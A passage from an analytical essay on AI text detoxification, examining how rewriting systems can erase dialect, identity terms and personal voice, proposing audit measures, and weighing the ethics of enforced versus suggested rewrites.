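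The published examples give another reason for doubt. For a post that calls a woman shallow, GPT-5's Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian versions are all "Your behaviour is superficial and disappointing", in identical wording that would pass as Standard Arabic. In the post about atheists, the author addresses the reader as "brother". GPT-5 replaced this with local words for "man" or "mate" in the Levantine and Egyptian versions and omitted it from the Standard one. The prompt asked for this, but the result sounds like a typical speaker from another region instead of the author.

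A direct test would identify each author's variety, ask for a rewrite in that variety and have its speakers compare the two.

### Between AAE and mainstream English

For AAE, the closest evidence comes from translation. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models could rewrite AAE as mainstream American English and the reverse. Four AAE speakers produced 346 pairs by writing mainstream versions of texts from tweets, Reddit, interviews, focus groups and hip-hop lyrics, keeping the meaning and tone as close as they could. GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a smaller fine-tuned model then rewrote the texts in both directions. The prompts for the GPT models did not mention offensive language.

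AAE speakers rated a sample of the results on five-point scales. They rated the GPT models' mainstream English as more human-sounding and closer to the intended variety than the models' AAE, but less faithful to the meaning and tone of the source. The models could produce fluent mainstream English without interpreting the AAE correctly.

In one source text, the speaker has "been wilding since a juvi". The human translator took this to mean that the speaker had been wild since childhood. ChatGPT wrote that the speaker had behaved recklessly "since my time in juvenile detention", inventing a period in custody. The models handled "ain't", double negatives and the habitual "be" (as in "he be running") well. They handled forms that look like mainstream English but mean something else less well, such as "it used to be broken controllers", which means "there used to be broken controllers".

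The models also removed a larger share of offensive words when they turned AAE into mainstream English than when they did the reverse. Some reduction is normal, since the human translations averaged 0.25 offensive words per text, compared with 0.33 in the originals. But removing offensive words cannot fully explain the lost meaning, because the models' mainstream English also got lower ratings for meaning and tone when the texts contained no offensive words.

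A detoxification system could therefore fail an AAE speaker by mistaking the dialect for abuse, as toxicity classifiers do, or by misunderstanding the message it is supposed to keep. The models in the study are too old for their error rates to be a good guide to how often models from late 2026 make these mistakes.

An example from Hallinan and colleagues shows that removing abuse and removing dialect are separate changes. The source text is a racist joke about slavery, "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton." ParaGeDi removed a dialect feature by changing the grammar to "nobody has time", but it kept the abusive reference to cotton. MaRCo replaced "cotton" with "up" and kept "ain't nobody", as a detoxification system should.

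### Spelling and mixed languages

Some writers have a recognisable way of spelling, which a system can erase by correcting it. Tatar, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, uses the Russian alphabet with some extra letters. Many people have no Tatar keyboard and type the most similar-looking Russian letters instead, so Dementieva and colleagues told their Tatar annotators to preserve these substitutions.

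Alimova, Monogov and colleagues added 701 Tatar examples in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). For texts written using only Russian letters, they supplied two references, one in the writer's spelling and one in correct Tatar. In their prompt, they also instructed large language models to keep the writer's alphabet and leave mistakes uncorrected.

The researchers did not report how often the models obeyed these rules, but they found that most changed the text too much. On the competition's Tatar data, GPT-5 Chat scored 0.73 for embedding similarity and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for deleting listed words and 0.94 for the human references. Alimova and colleagues suspect that the models are not proficient enough in Tatar, especially its slang. But the scores don't distinguish between rephrasing an insult and tidying up the spelling.

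The language of the prompt can also affect the spelling. When the researchers prompted mT0 in Russian, its output often used only Russian letters. An author who took care to use Tatar letters could lose them because of a setting that only the developer sees.

Other writers mix languages. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* describes its data as capturing such mixtures, but one of its ten sample pairs removes the mixing. The source, "O useless gan", combines Yorùbá with an English word to call someone very useless. The reference rewrite is entirely in Yorùbá and tells the person that their actions could do some good with correction. In another pair, "there is no hope for you" becomes "there is hope for you if you work hard", which reverses the claim. Because the system reuses its stored pairs, a user who typed either insult would get the same rewrite.

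### Personal voice

Two studies have measured the loss of personal voice more directly, though their models had to improve the writing rather than detoxify it. The results are still relevant because detoxification systems increasingly use the same kind of model.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) collected texts by people whose traits they knew, mostly from questionnaires. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish the texts, then used classifiers trained on the originals to predict each writer's traits from both versions. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores. The last column is the drop in F1 after polishing, divided by the difference between the original score and the score for random guessing.

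| Trait | Original text | Polished text | Random guessing | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Polishing lowered the classifiers' scores by only 5 to 9 points, but the classifiers had not been much better than guessing to begin with. They lost at least a third of their advantage over guessing for every trait, and most of it for age. Their errors were also skewed towards classifying authors as male, as Democrats, and as older and less empathetic than they were.

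Most of this would be invisible to a developer who checked only embedding similarity, since 87 percent of the similarity scores were above 0.95.

The table probably overstates the loss somewhat. The classifiers were not trained on polished text, so they may have failed partly because it differed from their training data. A classifier trained on polished text might detect features that these missed.

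Sourati and colleagues looked at individual kinds of words. In the original texts, women used more words for negative emotions than men did, and polishing removed most of the difference. Other losses are less convincing. The researchers count the link between extraversion and pronoun use as lost, but the correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to stop being statistically significant.

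The result for swearing matters most for detoxification. How much people swore was related to their openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, both before and after polishing. A system designed to remove swear words would probably remove these links too.

In the other study, *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to sort the abstracts of English research papers by the author's native language, using eight groups: American English, British English and six other languages. When a language model rewrote the abstracts, the classifiers' F1 scores fell by 0.15 to 0.35, depending on the models and the age of the abstracts.

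British English became much harder to detect after rewriting. In abstracts from 2015 or earlier, one classifier identified 56 percent of the British texts before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11 percent afterwards, slightly less than the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing. It labeled many more texts American after the rewriting than before.

Utami and Sasano call these results an upper bound on what happens in practice, because authors rarely have a model rewrite everything. They also inferred native languages from names and institutions, so some labels may be wrong. The traces had started to fade before ChatGPT existed. The classifiers' scores fell more between abstracts from 2015 or earlier and those from 2016 to 2022 than afterwards, perhaps because machine translation had improved.

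Language models often change more than the insult when they detoxify a post, which is likely to damage the writer's voice more than replacing the insult alone. GPT-5's Standard Arabic rewrites, the most lightly edited in AraDetox, changed 62 percent of the characters, compared with 33 percent for human-written rewrites in another Arabic dataset. The comparison is rough because the two datasets started from different posts.

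### What can happen to a group name

The right way to treat a group name depends on its role in the sentence. Replacing a slur with a neutral term works when the rest of the sentence is harmless. "That [slur] next door lent me his drill" can become "That gay guy next door lent me his drill", which keeps both the fact and the neighbor's identity.

Replacing a slur with a neutral term for the same group works less well when the rest of the sentence is hostile. In one sentence that Hallinan and colleagues tested, the speaker would not eat food touched by someone they describe with a slur for disabled people. "A disabled person" would keep the target, but the sentence would still express disgust at disabled people. MaRCo wrote "a human being", so the speaker now refuses food that anyone has touched. ParaGeDi wrote "a monk", which transfers the disgust to a group the speaker never mentioned.

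Replacing a group name with "people" can be equally misleading. In another of their examples, the speaker hates living somewhere because "There's so many black people around." MaRCo deletes only the word "black", so a racist remark becomes a complaint about crowds. In CondBERT's version, the speaker "could be living here" among "so many other nice people", and in ParaGeDi's, the speaker has lived there for a long time. All three rewrites are free of racism, but none conveys why the speaker hates the place. When the name is incidental, as in a complaint about a gay couple's loud music, removing it loses a harmless fact without making the sentence less abusive.

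The loss is more personal when people are describing themselves. If "As a gay man, I'm sick of this shitty clinic" becomes "I'm unhappy with this clinic", the rewrite drops the speaker's identity and the hint that it may be related to the complaint. Classifier bias makes this mistake more likely. In a test by Welbl and colleagues, Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.89 to a cheerful machine-written greeting whose speaker says they are gay. A system that generated several rewrites and chose the one with the lowest toxicity score would tend to pick one without the word "gay".

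A reclaimed slur may refer to a particular person rather than a group. In one text from the translation study by Deas and colleagues, an AAE speaker complains that people will not "let a" n-word "know" what is going on, meaning "let me know". GPT-4 removed the word and wrote about informing "someone", so the complaint was no longer about the speaker. Substituting "a Black person" would also be wrong. A good rewriter has to identify the person the word refers to, and when friends use the word in a friendly way, it may be best to change nothing.

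### When keeping the name keeps the hostility

Sentences are hardest to detoxify when their hostility depends on naming the group. In one sample of rewritten training data in *Detoxification for LLM*, a bookseller admits to feeling uneasy when "a black male enters my bookshop". The rewritten sentence contains no slur or swear word and still names the targeted group, but it remains prejudiced.

Removing "black" would make the bookseller confess to unease about men in general, which is a different confession and probably a false one. Replacing "uneasy" with "curious" would remove the prejudice but attribute a feeling to the bookseller that the original doesn't express. If the prejudice counts as abuse, the text can't be detoxified without changing its meaning.

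GPT-5's Standard Arabic rewrite of the post about atheists keeps the group's name but adds "some", so that only some atheists lack logic. Few people would dispute that about any large group. The post's author had insulted all atheists, so the rewrite makes the author sound fairer than they were. In the Gulf version, atheists in general are shallow thinkers, which is closer to the author's view but still demeaning.

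A developer has to decide in advance which of these results to accept. For a tool that makes suggestions to authors, it is probably best to offer no rewrite and explain why, since the author can still choose to make a narrower claim. For training data, filtering out the sentence keeps a model from learning either the prejudice or a false version of it. In both cases, evaluation should not reward a system for keeping the group's name, because naming the group is part of the harm.

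*Detoxification for LLM* also includes a sample sentence about a black customer who once asked the speaker whether they were racist. The customer's race explains why the question came up, so a rewrite should keep that detail. A program that only counted how often the word "black" survived would score this sentence and the one about the bookshop as equally successful.

### Measuring how often group names survive

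There appears to be no published audit of how often detoxification systems keep harmless group names, or whether they keep some groups' names more often than others'. The evidence consists of examples like those above, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and a few related measurements and warnings. Hallinan and colleagues, for instance, warn that the difficulty of separating toxic from non-toxic meaning "may risk minimizing marginalized groups' speech", but they did not measure this.

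An audit would be simple to run. For a group g, take N source texts that contain abuse but name the group harmlessly, and let K be the number of rewrites that still name it. The retention rate is

R(g) = K / N,

and the retention gap between groups a and b is R(a) − R(b).

Suppose a developer writes 200 versions of "As a …, I'm sick of this shitty clinic", with different places and complaints, and fills the blank with each of four terms. These are invented results:

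| Term | Rewrites that keep it | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight man | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Gay man | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Christian | 188 of 200 | 94% |
| Muslim | 164 of 200 | 82% |

The overall rate is 86.5 percent, but it differs by 20 points between straight and gay men and by 12 points between Christians and Muslims. The complaints are the same for every term, so differences in what the groups complain about cannot explain the gaps.

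With 200 sentences for each term, the 95 percent margin of error for the 20-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap is clearly real. With only 20, the margin would be about 21 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

The developer also needs a suitable list of terms. Xu and colleagues published a list of 26 words for minority groups in their study of how steering affects language models. It would be a useful start, but it contains "blacks" and not "black", so a developer using it would miss MaRCo's change from "black people" to "people". It also has no terms for disabled people, and none for majority groups, such as "straight" or "Christian", which are needed to calculate the gap.

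A word list alone will make mistakes when used to check whether a rewrite still names the group. It can miss the name when a rewrite changes "gay" to "homosexual" or replaces a slur with a neutral term. It can also pass a rewrite such as "I'm sick of this clinic and its gay men", which contains the right words but turns a self-description into an attack. A person should therefore read every rewrite that seems to have lost the name and a sample of those that seem to have kept it.

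A system that copied every source unchanged would have a retention rate of 100 percent, so the developer should report the rate next to a measure of how much abuse the system removed. The developer should also report sentences like the one about the bookshop separately, because a system could otherwise raise its retention rate by preserving prejudice.

### A matched-pair test for dialect

Dialect usually affects the whole sentence, so testing how a system handles it requires matched pairs like those researchers use to test classifiers. Here both sentences are abusive, such as "Them idiots ain't never warned her" and "Those idiots never warned her". People who speak both varieties should check that the two sentences are equally rude and mean the same thing. The system then rewrites both, and raters who know both varieties decide whether each rewrite keeps the meaning.

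For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the rewrite of the mainstream sentence keeps the meaning and 0 if it does not, and let aᵢ be the same for the AAE sentence. The average difference over n pairs is

D = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ).

A positive value means that the system serves mainstream speakers better. Here are invented results for 100 pairs:

| | AAE rewrite keeps the meaning | AAE rewrite loses the meaning |
|---|---|---|
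| **Mainstream rewrite keeps the meaning** | 81 | 11 |
| **Mainstream rewrite loses the meaning** | 3 | 5 |

The system keeps the meaning of 92 mainstream sentences and 84 AAE sentences, so D is 0.08. Only the 14 pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of unequal treatment. In 11 of them, the system keeps the meaning of only the mainstream sentence, and in the other 3, only the AAE sentence. If the system treated both dialects equally, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time, so the developer should test more pairs before drawing a conclusion.

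D does not show whether the dialect survives, because the rewrite "They never warned her" would keep the meaning of both sentences about the warning. Raters should therefore also say whether each rewrite of an AAE sentence is still in AAE, as "They ain't never warned her" would be. The share of these rewrites still in AAE is the dialect retention rate. AAE speakers should make this judgement, because the automatic dialect detector used on web pages often misclassified lists of search terms as AAE.

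The same method works for harmless pairs, where the system should change nothing. If it rewrites "I saw his ass yesterday" but leaves "I saw him yesterday" alone, it has treated dialect as abuse. The 346 pairs from the translation study would suit this version of the test. Their AAE texts average one offensive word for every three texts, so at least two thirds contain none. Deas and colleagues offer the data to researchers who sign an agreement on how they will use it.

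## When removing a speaker's words is a wrong

Suppose a forum user writes "Them idiots ain't never warned her" and the forum publishes "They never warned her" under the user's name. An audit could show how often this happens and to whom, but not whether it wrongs the user. The argument that it does has four premises:

- Premise 1: Readers take the rewrite for the speaker's own words.
- Premise 2: Dialect and identity language are part of what the speaker says.
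- Premise 3: Some groups lose more of this language than others.
- Premise 4: The speaker did not agree to the change.
- Conclusion: Rewriting wrongs those speakers.

The argument combines a complaint about misrepresentation with one about unequal treatment. Only the second depends on Premise 3, because any speaker can object to being misrepresented, however others are treated. The complaint about unequal treatment would remain even if the forum told readers about every change.

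### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true when a platform changes messages silently. Roblox tells everyone in the chat that it has rephrased a message, so readers know the wording is not entirely the sender's. They may still imagine the original was worse than "Hurry tf up!" In Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat*, Glyn Moody calls the feature a "dangerous proof of concept". He worries that others will build systems that alter opinions as well as swear words and show the altered version to everyone except the author, but he doesn't name a platform that does this.

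Premise 2 is hard to deny when people describe themselves, since "as a gay man" states a fact. Dialect is more open to dispute, but Chronis's point that language has social functions besides describing the world supports including it. Some users also care about their style. In *DeMod*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 users of the Chinese platform Weibo about a tool for revising toxic posts, and one who said "I value my usual speaking style" did not want overly formal revisions. But the premise doesn't cover every swear word. Removing "tf" from "Hurry tf up!" loses some emphasis but probably nothing about who the speaker is.

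Premise 3 is a plausible inference from the unequal errors of toxicity classifiers, but nobody seems to have measured the resulting losses in rewriting.

Premise 4 depends on what counts as agreement. Accepting a ban on swearing means agreeing that the platform may block a message, which is different from agreeing that it may write another one and send it in the user's name. A platform therefore cannot show that users agreed to rewriting just by pointing out that they accepted such a ban when they signed up. Roblox consulted its Teen Council and quotes two members who like the feature. Consulting users is a good way to design a product, but those two members cannot consent for everyone else.

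### The harms that Xu and colleagues describe

Xu and colleagues write that if a detoxified language model handles AAE poorly, AAE speakers may have to switch to White-aligned English to get good results. They call this a microaggression, a small slight against a minority, and say it can cause psychological harm and discourage people from using the technology at all.

They also argue that a system which avoids identity terms silences people's identities. This can strengthen existing stigma in society and lead people to stigmatise themselves, with long-term effects on their health. Their example is Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. A model that handles only White-aligned English similarly implies that AAE is "bad" English.

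Xu and colleagues did not measure any of these effects on people. Their finding that detoxified models did worse with AAE makes it plausible that speakers would feel pressure to switch dialect, but the claims about health and stigma rest on other research and on argument.

Rewriting could cause similar harms even though the speaker doesn't have to switch dialects, because the system can change the dialect itself and everyone else sees the correction. Roblox presents this visibility as an advantage, because all users learn from a rephrased message what language the platform allows. If a system also "corrected" AAE, users would learn that the dialect was against the rules.

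### The case for rewriting

A platform that does not rewrite a message it considers abusive may delete it instead. Deleting the post about the clinic would remove the accusation as well as the dialect. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025) argue more generally that removing a post or blocking its author cannot separate one distressing element from the valuable content around it.

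The defence that a rewrite does less damage than deletion works only if the platform would have been justified in deleting the message. "I saw his ass yesterday" should stay as it is, so this defence doesn't excuse rewriting it. Unlike a rewrite, deletion also doesn't attribute new words to anyone, and some people would rather say nothing than have a platform misquote them.

The people who receive abuse have interests too. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people had seen online abuse and 10 to 20 percent had been direct targets. It links exposure to depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The targets did not agree to the abuse, and many belong to the same minorities whose language a biased system might erase. If speakers could veto every change, the people who most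 wanted to hurt someone would refuse.

This is a strong reason to remove abuse, but not to remove dialect or a harmless group name. The clinic's staff benefit when "idiots" is removed, but not when "ain't never warned" becomes "never warned". A platform can defend the dialect change only as an unavoidable side effect of removing the insult, and that defence fails if a more careful system could have removed the insult alone.

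Finally, authors may welcome a rewrite. People sometimes post in anger and regret it later, and 28 of the 30 people Li and colleagues interviewed wanted a tool that would make revising a post less work.

### Three ways to arrange it

The argument's force depends on who decides whether to use the rewrite. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Premise it defeats | What remains |
|---|---|---|
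| A suggestion the author may refuse | The speaker did not agree | Some groups may get more unwanted suggestions |
| A rewrite shown only to readers who choose it | Readers take the rewrite for the speaker's words | The speaker has not agreed, and losses may be unequal |
| An enforced rewrite | None if it is silent; with a notice, readers know the words are not all the speaker's | The speaker has not agreed, and losses may be unequal |

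An author who accepts a suggested rewrite adopts its words, so readers are right to treat them as the author's. Protasov and colleagues recommend offering detoxified text as a suggestion and leaving the final choice to the user.

Li and colleagues' tool, DeMod, shows why it matters whether a post's author can reject a rewrite. DeMod tries to preserve an author's style by learning from their earlier posts. It replaces some words in harmless posts with toxic ones, then gives ChatGPT the pairs as examples of how to detoxify a post in that author's style. But in the paper's demonstration, a post says that some celebrities' fans "bully female artists", and DeMod suggests calling the fans' attitude towards the artists "perplexing", which removes the accusation. The author can reject this suggestion, but an enforced rewrite would be published regardless.

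But agreement can be shallow. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of students using AI writing suggestions, notes that commercial tools often present a list of revisions with a single prompt to accept them. Someone who accepts the whole list may not have considered each change. Even help that people choose can take away some of their voice. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), participants rated AI-assisted replies to hateful posts as more effective but less authentic. A detoxification tool should therefore show each change separately and make it easy to keep the original wording.

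Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes posts only for the person who installed it. The user describes what they want to avoid, and the extension blurs, replaces or rewrites matching parts of their Reddit feed. A badge marks each changed post.

The author still hasn't agreed to the change, but authors have a weaker claim over how a stranger chooses to read a post than over what a platform publishes in their name. One of the 12 people interviewed for the project said they did not want to stop others from talking, but did not want to have to see everything either. In two user studies, the tool increased people's sense of agency and safety. The research dealt mainly with personal triggers, such as food pictures for someone with an eating disorder, and did not ask the posts' authors how they felt. With abusive posts, a reader may also reply to the softened version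 and misjudge the dispute.

Roblox's enforced rewriting is easier to defend than silent rewriting of whole messages because it comes with a notice and is limited to profanity. But Roblox describes profanity as only the start and hopes eventually to stop using hash signs altogether. The more kinds of language it rephrases, the more likely it is to change something that matters to the speaker. Roblox could answer much of the objection about agreement by letting senders choose between sending the rephrased message and sending nothing.

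### What people do with prompts and suggestions

Three studies show how people respond when they keep control of the final wording.

In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested a Twitter prompt that asked people to review an offensive reply before posting it but did not suggest new wording. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun laws and gave one person in some pairs suggestions from GPT-3. Li and colleagues let Weibo users try DeMod for a week.

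| Study | Participants | Response | Effect on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katsaros and colleagues | 219,052 | 22% of prompted tweets revised, 9% cancelled, 69% sent unchanged | 6.4% fewer offensive replies sent |
| Argyle and colleagues | 1,574 | About two thirds of suggestions accepted | Partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points better |
| Li and colleagues | 35 | About 4.5 requests for a revision per person | Not measured |

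The Twitter result comes from a six-week randomised trial, so it is good evidence that the prompt caused the reduction. The total number of replies did not fall significantly, which suggests the prompt did not generally silence people. Offensive responses to the prompted tweets also fell, from 3.1 to 2.9 percent of all responses.

However, people left to revise on their own often did little to make their tweets less offensive. Some only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks. The researchers examined 100 revised tweets and found that 37 had become less offensive, 60 were equally offensive and three were worse. About 8 percent of all prompts therefore led to a milder tweet. Roblox reports that its warnings and time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5 percent, a similarly modest result, but its announcement gives no figures for rephrasing.

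The suggestions in the gun-law experiment restated the other person's view, acknowledged it or made the message more polite. Participants who received a suggestion could send it, edit it or keep their own words. Their partners felt better understood and became more willing to respect political opponents, while views on gun policy changed no more than in ordinary conversations. The participants who received suggestions did not rate the conversation as better, and Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effect nearly three months later.

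The high acceptance rate calls for some caution. The paper reports 1,798 accepted suggestions but elsewhere counts 899 original messages replaced by suggestions, exactly half as many. The accepted versions covered the same topics as the originals but contained more hedging and agreement, so writers may have accepted a change in how firmly they expressed their views. The study did not test whether the accepted versions kept the writers' dialect or personal voice.

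Intervening after someone has posted may be less effective. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot. Their experiment with 893 people found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month. The comparison is loose, because talking about past behaviour is very different from getting help with a particular message.

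### Suggestions can still be unfair

Even a tool that never changes a word without permission can interrupt some people more than others. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a share f of a group's harmless messages, and authors accept a share a of the suggested rewrites. The group then loses its original wording in a share

L = f · a

of its harmless messages. If f is 5 percent for one group and 25 percent for another, and both accept 40 percent of suggestions, they lose 2 and 10 percent. An enforced rewrite would make a equal to 1, so the losses would be 5 and 25 percent. The right to refuse reduces the damage but leaves it five times as high for one group, and people who refuse every suggestion still have to deal with the interruptions.

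The Twitter trial does not show whether this happened. Before the trial, annotators judged 95 percent of a sample of flagged tweets to be toxic, but annotators can misread dialect too. The researchers compared users by how many prompts they received, not by dialect or social group. They acknowledge that someone defending themselves against abuse might find a prompt unjustified.

Warner and colleagues held four workshops with 18 people: researchers, experts on online abuse, moderators and people who regretted sending toxic messages. The participants discussed a hypothetical phone keyboard that would warn people about toxic messages as they typed. They worried that it would misread friends who insult each other affectionately. They also objected to treating "men are trash" and "women are trash" as equivalent, because that ignores the history of misogyny.

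Warner and colleagues warn of "algorithmic conformity", in which people gradually adjust their language to suit the algorithm. This is desirable when someone stops being abusive, but not when a classifier leads minority speakers to avoid their own dialect. The usual measure of success, a lower toxicity score, can't distinguish the two. *RECAST* (2021), for instance, describes a tool that highlights toxic words and offers alternatives. In two large user evaluations, it helped people lower their toxicity scores, but a speaker could also lower their score by replacing harmless AAE with White-aligned English.

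Workshop participants also identified ways to misuse such a keyboard. People could compete for the highest toxicity score, take a warning as proof that an insult would hurt, or keep editing until the abuse escaped detection. But participants also thought warnings could help people who were angry or did not realise their words were hurtful. These are informed predictions about an imaginary tool, so they do not show how common the misuse or the benefits would be.

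Some of the unfairness is avoidable. Twitter limited prompts to two per person per day, which caps the burden on people whose messages the classifier often mislabels. Warner and colleagues suggest letting communities correct a classifier's mistakes, although a racist forum could use the same power to approve racism. Argyle and colleagues used no classifier and offered suggestions at regular intervals, whatever the message's tone. This treats every group's messages alike, but it interrupts many people who have written nothing offensive, and the suggested wording could still favour one dialect.
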